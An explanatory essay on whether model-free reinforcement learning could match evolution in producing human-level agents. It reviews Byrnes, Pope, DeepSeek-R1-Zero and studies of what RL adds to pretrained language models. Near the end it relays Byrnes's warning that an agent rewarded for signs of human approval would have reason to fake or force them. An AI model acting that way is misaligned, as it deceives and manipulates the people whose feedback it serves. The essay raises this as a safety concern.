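The choice of category settles very little, because one model-free method can succeed where another fails. The Q-learner that stored two numbers was also model-free, and no amount of computation would have brought it to human level. Evolution's success supports the claim only if RL shares whatever made evolution succeed or has a substitute for it. In particular, the network must be able to represent the kind of learner that evolution produced, and training must be able to find it.

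### Two ways to match the parts

Training a machine learning model can naturally be compared either to evolution or to a single lifetime. Byrnes prefers the comparison to a lifetime.

| In nature | If training corresponds to evolution | If training corresponds to a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Updates to the weights | The work of engineers |
| Genome | Weights | Code, including the learning rule and the reward |
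| Learning within a lifetime | Changes to the hidden state while the weights stay fixed | Updates to the weights |
| Number of surviving offspring | Reward | Whether engineers keep the design |
| Hunger, pain and pleasure | Internal rewards, if the network develops any | Reward |
| Culture | What agents learn from each other | Training data |

The claim about RL depends on training corresponding to evolution, and the worst mismatch between them is in the amount of information involved. Recording the strength of every synapse in a brain might take roughly 80,000 times as many bits as the human genome can hold. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes infers from a similar comparison that people learn almost everything they know within their lifetimes. He concedes that synapse count is a poor measure of how much information a brain stores, but thinks the conclusion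 holds even under very conservative assumptions.

The genome holds less information than the brain's memory, but an ordinary recurrent network has the opposite proportions. If its 1,000 units all connect to each other, it has a million weights, which correspond to the genome, and a hidden state of 1,000 numbers, which corresponds to the brain's memory.

A genome is too small to hold an adult's knowledge, so natural selection had to favour brains that could learn. Training is under no such pressure because it can store a lot of knowledge directly in the network's weights. Researchers could restore the pressure by giving the network a large external memory or letting it change some of its own weights as it acts, but the standard algorithms do neither.

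The inner loop also gets far less time. A game of Dota 2 gave agents about 45 minutes, while the people who planned the Moon landing had been learning for decades. An agent with 45 minutes to learn would have to start out knowing most of what planning a Moon landing requires.

### What Byrnes thinks evolution produced

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues against a specific picture of how AI will develop, which has three features. First, people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. Second, the search does most of the design work, so the programmers don't understand what it has found. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent without the outer one running. Byrnes expects human-level AI to have at most two of these features.

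Byrnes's reasons start with the brain. He thinks the cortex and some connected areas run a learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of the world and chooses actions that will lead to reward. In his view, other parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, calculate the reward, which is positive for eating when hungry and negative for pain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he classes brain-like AI as model-based RL and thinks its safety problems would have more in common with MuZero's than with a language model's. His January 2026 post *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* still describes the brain as combining large-scale learning algorithms with specific evolved reflexes.

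On this view, natural selection first produced the drives and the learning algorithm, and these then produced each person's desires and plans over a lifetime. Byrnes expects AI developers to write the learning algorithm and the reward themselves, which leaves only the second step to training.

If he is right about the brain, evolution's model-free search only had to find a model-based algorithm, and that algorithm builds the planner during childhood. Someone who cites evolution in support of model-free RL is then citing a search over learning algorithms, which differs from adjusting one policy until it plays well.

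Byrnes also argues that engineers would be better than an automated search at designing a learning algorithm. Automated search suits programs that run quickly and are very complicated, such as image classifiers, which have to capture what every kind of truck looks like. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run. Engineers built flying machines by studying wings and air rather than by breeding thousands of simulated birds. This argument is persuasive about what people will do, but it doesn't address whether model-free RL could produce human-level agents.

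### Three difficulties for an automated search

Some of Byrnes's other arguments do bear on the claim, including one about time. If an inner learner needs weeks or months to build up an understanding of the world, each round of the outer search takes at least that long. Parallel computers can test many learners at once, but they can't start a generation until the previous one has finished.

Humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, or 300,000 generations of 20 years. If each simulated lifetime took a month, running that many generations in sequence would take 25,000 years. Finishing in ten years would require running each lifetime in about 18 minutes. Gradient training might need far fewer generations, and a slow run isn't impossible in principle, but a budget of 10^41 operations doesn't account for this time limit.

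A second difficulty is that training doesn't reward the ability to learn a subject if the network's weights already store it. If the task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions, training can succeed by producing a network that learns from the book or one that already contains the biology. Evolution avoided this problem because genomes couldn't store the biology. Byrnes found it hard to see how training could produce a network that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can also extend it without limit. Part of the answer is to keep changing the facts, as the researchers did with the slot machines and with AdA's hidden rules, so that stored facts stop being useful. But it's unclear whether a network that learns which objects react with each other could also learn something like biology, where each idea depends on many earlier ones.

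The third difficulty is efficiency. A network that mostly multiplies matrices can imitate computer memory, but only far more slowly than a memory chip. An automated search might therefore find the right learning algorithm in a form that runs orders of magnitude too slowly. One commenter answered that researchers can choose a network whose operations suit the hardware, and guessed that the slowdown would be well under a factor of ten, but neither side measured it. Even with a thousandfold slowdown, evolution's computation would be enough for 5 × 10^13 human lifetimes, about 500 times as many as there have ever been, so this is the least worrying of the three difficulties.

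### An outer loop that finds a learner

One reply to Byrnes is that the claim was always about two levels of learning. In the comments on *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, one critic says that RL resembles evolution because it shapes the large-scale structure of a network, much as evolution shaped that of the brain. Training might turn the first few layers into a visual system and another region into a language system. The critic expects training eventually to shape how the network updates its own weights as well.

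Byrnes accepts that outer loops are useful for adjusting an algorithm that people have designed, but doubts they can provide enough information to design one from scratch. His example is a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate values. He calculates that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information. The rest was human-written code, probably thousands of lines, and the researchers had made sure that known algorithms were among the options.

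He also noted in 2021 that, as far as he knew, automated searches for whole learning algorithms had never produced state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL's learning rule has since weakened that part of his argument. But people still designed the agents that used the rule, so it is a step towards what evolution did but far from repeating it.

Another commenter thought that slow progress in this kind of research should raise estimates of the computation needed from about 10^28 operations to about 10^33. This is a guess, but it illustrates how someone could find Byrnes's case fairly convincing, raise their estimate by a factor of 100,000, and still have an estimate 100 million times smaller than the amount evolution used.

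The main remaining disagreement is whether a system can be generally intelligent if its weights never change after training. Byrnes thinks it can't. A bicycle mechanic gradually learns thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks and how it feels to the rider, and can recall the right one without searching a list. In his view, a hidden state or a pile of notes becomes harder to use as it grows, and only changes to the synapses keep so much knowledge organised. His critics answer that a network could learn to organise an external memory just as well.

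If Byrnes is right, model-free RL could still reach human level, but only if the network can rewrite its own weights and training discovers a good rule for doing so.

### A billion updates, then deletion

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who predict it often point out that human abilities grew very quickly in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that this history doesn't support the prediction, starting from what happens at death.

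Pope explains that explosion by how wasteful evolution had been. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, there are about 1.2 billion brain updates for every step that evolution takes. Culture let people pass some of their learning on. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as an evolutionary one, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the assumptions were far off.

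Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computation into one large run and keep the weights throughout. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which used 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop. He concludes that there is no reserve of wasted learning that an AI could suddenly start using, although he thinks AI progress could still speed up for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

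Pope's conclusion depends on training staying unlike evolution. He says that if a process restarted every learner from scratch, progress would leap suddenly once learners could build on their predecessors' work. So the more closely researchers copied evolution to test the claim about RL, the more reason they would have to expect long stagnation followed by very fast progress.

### Whether throwing less away would save computation

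Pope's argument also suggests that 10^41 operations may be far more than necessary. Most of that computation ran the nervous systems of animals that died within days or years, and what they had learned was lost. Every generation of mammals had to relearn how to move and recognise objects, whereas a network that keeps its weights has to learn these things only once.

The saving is hard to estimate, and the figure of 1.2 billion is a poor guide to it. Most of evolution's computation took place in worms, and the best-studied nematode grows from egg to adult in about four days, which is roughly 700,000 updates per generation at two updates a second. Worms also learn little, so less learning was lost when they died.

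Some of evolution's apparent waste was useful, too. Natural selection could favor brains that learned well only after they had a chance to learn, so each lifetime served as a test of the genome. The loss of a brain's knowledge at death also kept up the pressure to learn, as the small genome did, because each new brain had to learn for itself. If training preserves everything a network learns, the network may keep getting better at its own world without becoming good at learning about a new one.

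As a compromise, creatures in Kokotajlo's imagined Crystal Nights world can copy learned parts of their brains into their offspring. Byrnes objected that if knowledge and the learning algorithm are mixed together, nobody can tell which parts to copy and which to improve. Designers could keep the two separate, but then they would be doing some of the design work that the search was supposed to do.

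### Which differences matter most

RL's clearest advantage over evolution is its use of gradients. A researcher could measure how each of a million weights affects a score by changing them one at a time, but that would take a million trials. When the score is a known formula, backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, measures all million effects with about as much computation as a few runs. RL gets only part of this benefit, because it backpropagates through the network but not through the environment. The gradient shows how to make an action more likely, but the agent still has to learn from noisy returns whether the action was good.

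RL agents can also get a reward at every step, whereas evolution's measure of success is closer to the number of grandchildren after fifty years. Animals do get frequent signals from hunger and pain, which makes the difference smaller, but those signals had to evolve. Designers can write some reward signals themselves, and they can also test directly for intelligence.

Evolution had other advantages. It took place in a detailed physical world that didn't need to be simulated. It changed bodies along with brains, so hands and voices could improve together with the ability to use them. It also acted on enormous numbers of different lineages at once. Researchers can run a million copies of an agent, but if the copies share their weights, they all explore from the same starting point.

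Evolution could also change the structure of the brain, while a policy-gradient algorithm never adds units to the network. Byrnes thinks this matters because the brain has many specialised parts, including the hippocampus, which replays memories, and the basal ganglia, which he associates with RL. AlphaStar also had many specialised parts, which people designed. Other researchers think the human brain is mostly a larger version of an ordinary primate brain, in which case a large, fairly uniform network might be enough.

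RL's advantages mostly make the search faster, so a budget of 10^41 operations is more than RL needs in some respects. But several of evolution's advantages may determine whether the search can succeed at all, because extra computation won't help if the world is too simple or the network has the wrong structure.

### Genes, culture and a world without human data

Humans evolved the ability to accumulate knowledge outside their genes. If human-level goal pursuit depends on that knowledge, a population of agents trained without human data would have to develop its own culture.

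Pope makes the strongest case for culture. The structure of the human brain changed very little while human abilities grew most. People gained such a wide range of abilities because each generation gave the next better material to learn from. On this account, an engineer's advantage over a prehistoric hunter comes almost entirely from culture. Some people also cite feral children, who grew up with little human contact and often never learned to speak properly, but they are weak evidence because many had suffered severe neglect, which could have harmed them in other ways.

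Animals provide the best evidence that goal-directed behavior doesn't require culture. Octopuses use tools although they hatch without parents to teach them, and Betty the crow bent her wire without training. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also supports this view, since it applies to a lone agent. And somebody had to invent the first languages and tools without an older culture to learn them from. So choosing actions for their consequences probably doesn't require culture, but doing so across the range of situations that people can handle probably does.

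Once a population has human-like learners, creating a culture might take far less computation than evolution used. The brain activity of everyone who has ever lived comes to about a 500,000th of that amount. Getting a culture started is harder. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* points out that early humans had no incentive to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no incentive to listen if nobody was sharing any. RL agents would face the same problem, although one agent can learn by watching another that isn't trying to teach.

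An agent needs a motive to copy what it sees. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that people imitate others because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. People are more likely to take up skateboarding if they see someone they admire doing it, and less likely if they see someone they despise doing it. Evolution gave people social drives that make fitting in rewarding in itself. Agents rewarded only for winning would learn to imitate only where it helps them win. Designers could add a reward for copying, but they would then be supplying something that evolution had to produce.

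A culture also has to produce new ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. A single network that trains continuously can do some of this in its weights, without any teaching. New networks have to learn these ideas from older networks, as the XLand agents did. Pope compares human culture to this kind of transfer.

How much culture the simulated population must develop depends on what "human-level" means. A newborn knows almost nothing but can learn to be an engineer. If a trained agent counts as human-level because it could learn as much as a person, the population doesn't need to reinvent science first. Researchers could test that ability by giving the trained agent a human education, which would use human data for the test but not for training. If the agent has to be as capable as an educated adult when training ends, the simulated world must also contain enough history for its inhabitants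 to work out most of that education themselves.

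## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models, 2024 to 2026

AI companies build general-purpose systems differently from the way the claim about evolution describes. They first train a neural network to predict huge amounts of human writing, which is called *pretraining*. They then train the resulting language model with RL, rewarding it for correct answers or completed tasks. The RL stage is usually model-free and uses a policy-gradient algorithm related to the one used to train OpenAI Five. But the network has already absorbed a great deal of human knowledge before RL begins. Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to pretraining and whether developers could do without the human data.

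### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model with 671 billion weights, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), all from web pages and e-books. Developers usually train a model on worked examples before they start RL. Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

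Training then repeated this cycle:

1. The model gets a question whose answer a program can check, along with a short instruction to reason before answering.
2. It writes 16 separate answers.
3. A program gives one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for following the required format. It doesn't score the reasoning.
4. The algorithm makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

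The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, an *advantage* that depends on how the other answers to the same question did:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the mistake gets as much credit as the correction.

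Training took 10,400 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the final score to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's.

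The model also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through solving one equation, an intermediate version wrote "wait" several times, described an "aha moment" and started over. Training did not directly reward longer reasoning or self-correction, but both became more common because they led to correct answers more often.

The model had already seen many examples of reasoning before RL, so it did not necessarily invent self-correction. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and RL could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

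### What pretraining does for the search

Without that head start, a network would almost never produce a correct answer. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that stating the answer in the required form takes five particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. A network with random weights would write that sequence about once in 10^25 tries, which is less likely than guessing the lock with 80 choices. Even if it could try at every position in a 30,000-token answer, 5.3 million such answers would almost certainly contain no success. With no correct answers to compare with wrong ones, GRPO could not train the network to do mathematics.

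The pretrained model began with a success rate of 15.6%. If it had that chance on every question, 93% of its groups of 16 answers would include at least one correct answer. Real questions vary in difficulty, so some groups would still contain only failures, but the model would have plenty of correct answers to learn from. An agent starting from scratch has the most difficulty finding its first successes, and after pretraining the model could already produce them.

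### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

A higher score could mean that the model can solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Here is an invented example with two problems:

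| | Base model, 1 attempt | After RL, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After RL, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 20% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 10.5% | 45% | 96% | 50% |

RL more than quadrupled the average score on one attempt, but the trained model can no longer solve problem B at all. The base model (the model before RL) solves almost every problem if it gets enough attempts.

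Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a training run by the researchers themselves, the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the 256-attempt score fell.

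Because a model might reach the right answer by luck in so many attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained model wrote. They concluded that the RL methods of the time made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not teach them new ways to reason. Training a model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised its scores at every number of attempts.

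This conclusion depends on how many attempts count as a fair test. As Yue and colleagues point out, random typing would eventually solve any problem, so pass@k is evidence of ability only when $k$ is realistic. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 90% may also make a useless agent useful, especially on tasks with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of 20-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%.

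### A few words in each answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model with 4 billion weights, raising its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens, but it raised the base model's score to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain from RL.

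The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. Later choices contributed more, and the simple rules that the researchers tried for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the effect of those choices. In an answer of 6,200 tokens, 4% is about 250 choices. Each one changes the text that the model continues from, so a small number of well-placed choices can redirect the whole answer.

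The base model with borrowed tokens also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the RL-trained model solved 61.4%. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary RL training removes some useful variety along with the mistakes.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test with a similar result. It examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model, always choosing its most likely next token, solved only after RL. When allowed to vary its answers, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper still finds that longer training produced modest gains in reasoning itself, on top of much larger gains from formatting.

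### What longer training adds

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA study that argued RL needs more time and more varied tasks. It reported that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers describe in detail how they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, using about 16,000 GPU-hours.

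In long training runs, a model tends to settle on a narrow set of answers and stop exploring. The NVIDIA team countered this with a small penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, and replaced that copy with a newer one whenever progress stalled. The average one-attempt score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles, but these scores can't show whether the model gained new abilities.

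Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, offers a less exciting explanation for many such gains. Language models have a limit on how many tokens they may write, and an answer that hits the limit scores zero. Yang compared 20 released RL models with their base models and divided each gain into three parts:

- *finishing*, or reaching an answer before the limit
- *reliability*, or being right more often once finished
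- *reach*, or solving problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse

At tight token limits, RL raised scores mostly by helping models finish their answers. On one group of problems, RL models scored 68% with about 4,000 tokens, while their base models scored 44%. The base models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. When base models already had enough tokens to finish, RL mainly made them more reliable. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The 20 models included a later version of ProRL, whose entire gain in physics at the token limit used in its training came from finishing more answers.

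Yang's study is a preprint by one researcher, and eight attempts are too few to show that a base model can't solve a problem. But so few attempts should make new abilities look more common than they are, which makes the low figure for reach more striking. The choice of models, however, may have lowered that figure. All 20 started from models that had already learned to reason at length, many by copying a stronger model, so RL may have had less to add.

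### New strategies in a world small enough to check

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a tiny language of letters and replacement rules. They pretrained a network on single applications of the rules, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. Some strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within the limit of 256 tokens.

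Suppose one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". The string "bae" then takes two steps, first to "bc" and then to "a". After RL, the network often went straight from "bae" to "a". Pretraining had included no such combined steps, and the reward did not specify them. The network first improved at the basic rules, began to use combined steps after about 5,000 rounds of training, and used them more than basic steps by about round 12,500.

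On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits. Part of the gain is what Yang would call finishing, since the pretrained network might have solved more problems with a higher token limit. But the combined steps are new procedures, and the network reused them on problems it hadn't seen.

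Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared RL with training the network to copy its own successful answers. Copying improved the network faster at first but then stalled, because a successful answer can contain invalid steps and the network learned those too. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps that are common in failures become less likely.

These results suggest when RL can create new abilities. The network had already learned the basic rules, and 60% of its training problems were short enough to solve with them, so it got rewards from the start and had a gradual path to harder problems. Changing the pretraining also changed the strategies that emerged. So RL created new abilities, but from parts that pretraining had supplied. An agent that starts from scratch would have to acquire those parts through reward too.

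*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) adds evidence that the order of training matters. The researchers applied RL to a partly pretrained model without first showing it correct solutions to the same questions, and its scores improved with both one attempt and 32 attempts. They suspect that RL often seems to add little because earlier training has already shown the model the answers. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to match RL-trained models, so 32 may be too few to show whether RL taught the model to solve new problems.

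### How fast the returns shrink

If RL can add abilities, the next concern is how much more computation would help. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's success rate during RL follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. With $C$ for computation and $R_0$ for the starting success rate, the formula is

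$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation that produces half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues found that this curve fitted more reliably than the power laws that describe pretraining.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the ceiling usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then, a simpler law fits about as well, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. The two laws can agree for a long time and then give very different forecasts. In this invented example, the starting rate is 20%, the ceiling is 60%, $B$ is 1 and half the gain takes 10,000 GPU-hours:

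| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Equal gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 73% |
| 10,000,000 | 60% | 89% |

In the paper's own tests, both laws predicted mathematics scores well for up to twice the computation used to fit them. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. Neither law is much use for predicting the effect of a trillion times as much computation. The ceiling is also specific to a particular model, set of problems and training method, so changing any of these could raise it.

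### A million words for one bit

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects poor returns for a more general reason. A model learns something from every token it tries to predict during pretraining, but during RL it may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether its answer was right, and that result gives it at most one bit of information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that this reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

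DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning could provide at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, while its pretraining data contained about 2.8 million tokens for each answer. Feedback becomes sparser as tasks get harder and take longer. An agent that has to write a million tokens to finish a project gets at most one bit about whether it succeeded, and a month-long project would also provide at most one bit.

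In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare how much a model's score improves with more RL training and with more thinking time when it answers. He finds that the same gain takes either 100 times as much thinking or about 10,000 times as much RL. In *How Well Does RL Scale*, an online version of the essay, he guesses that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT model to the next would need about a million times as much RL. At that rate, the 2 × 10^14-fold gap between Grok 4 and evolution would be worth fewer than two and a half such steps. This is only an illustration, because a rate measured on a few pretrained models may not hold for agents trained from scratch.

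Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers that there is little data on RL scaling, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. There is also a mathematical objection. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining to learn the same amount, each further tenfold increase in computation would still help just as much. Returns would shrink faster only if RL became less efficient as training went on, which could well happen if each new ability requires longer tasks.

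A few million bits of reward information were enough to raise DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9%, because training only had to select among things the model could already do. Ord's argument is therefore a more serious problem for RL from scratch, where rewards would have to guide everything the network learns. A computation budget as large as evolution's could in principle supply enough bits, but only if the rewards were informative.

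### From answering questions to pursuing goals

Answering a mathematics question changes nothing outside the model's own text, but developers increasingly use RL on tasks where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. *KARL* (2026) used RL to train an agent to search for information this way. After three rounds, the agent did as well with one attempt as the base model did with eight, and better with two than the base model with sixteen. It also solved some tasks that the base model had failed. The researchers see this as evidence that RL added new abilities, although sixteen attempts are again too few to rule out Yue and colleagues' explanation.

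Making a series of searches to reach an answer is closer to goal-directed behaviour than answering a single question. A search is useful only for what it might find, and a reward for the final answer encourages the agent to choose searches that will help later. OpenAI Five had already learned to connect actions with distant rewards, but only within a single game. A language model can pursue a goal described in ordinary words, including one that never came up during RL.

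Written reasoning also makes some aspects of planning easier to study. Researchers had to edit the Sokoban network's internal activations to show that it used its plans, but they can edit a language model's reasoning as text. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced 4% of the tokens and nearly doubled the base model's score. Their experiment shows that the choice of these tokens affects the score, but not that the model was predicting consequences when it chose them.

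Experiments on pretrained models do not test whether RL could produce such agents from scratch, because pretraining already gives the model language, facts and many descriptions of people making and carrying out plans. People also write the tasks and supply the correct answers. An agent that makes a sensible plan for an unfamiliar project may be combining human plans from its training data.

These systems show that a simple model-free algorithm can make a network use its knowledge to pursue a goal, and that rewarding only results is enough to encourage checking and backtracking. This supports the part of the claim about evolution that says training on reward favours such behaviour once it appears. It does not settle the harder question of whether reward could also have produced the knowledge.

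### Whether to start without human data

In "The Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that developers should depend much less on human data. They think AI systems have already learned most of what they can from human writing, and that copying people can't produce discoveries that people haven't made. They want agents to act in the world over months or years and to learn from measurable results, such as a person's heart rate or exam scores, instead of from a human judge's opinion of each action. They also want agents to build models that predict what their actions will do, so they aren't arguing for model-free RL in particular.

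Their main evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without data from human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated around 100 million more through RL. However, both systems had a perfect test of success, and AlphaGo Zero also used the rules of Go to search through possible moves. Few tasks outside games and mathematics offer either advantage.

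Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, predicting the next word isn't a real goal because it doesn't involve changing the world, and a system without a goal can't tell whether an action was right. He therefore doubted that pretraining was a good foundation for learning from experience. He pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without anyone showing them examples of correct behaviour.

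Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that animals don't start from scratch either. A zebra can run soon after birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, because evolution prepared its brain in advance. Karpathy called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a network a useful starting point before RL begins.

This reply is a persuasive defence of what AI companies do. It also fits the version of the claim about evolution in which an outer search finds a good learner, because the zebra's head start came from a search with no human data. But pretraining gives a very different kind of head start. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek's base model can hold about 900 times as much information as the human genome. Pretraining therefore replaces much of what people get from culture and education as well as from evolution, but without the pressure to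 learn that a small genome created.

Like Silver and Sutton, Byrnes expects powerful AI to consist of RL agents that learn from experience. But in his April 2025 response to "The Era of Experience", he strongly disagreed with their suggestion that user feedback could keep the agents' rewards in line with what people want. An agent rewarded for signs of human approval has a reason to fake or force those signs if it becomes able to. Byrnes considers the design of a safe reward function an unsolved problem, and success at training without human data would make it more urgent.

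Silver has since left DeepMind to try the approach. Fortune (2026) reported that his company, Ineffable Intelligence, was formed in November 2025 and that he became a director in January 2026. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, announced an investment by the venture capital firm Sequoia. They describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation.

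That is much closer to the claim about evolution than anything the language-model companies are doing. So far it is an investor's description of an aim, and Huang and Lin don't say the learning algorithm would be model-free. They do say the agent would learn in "a world built to teach it". If the company succeeds, it will matter a great deal how much of the teaching its engineers had to build into that world.
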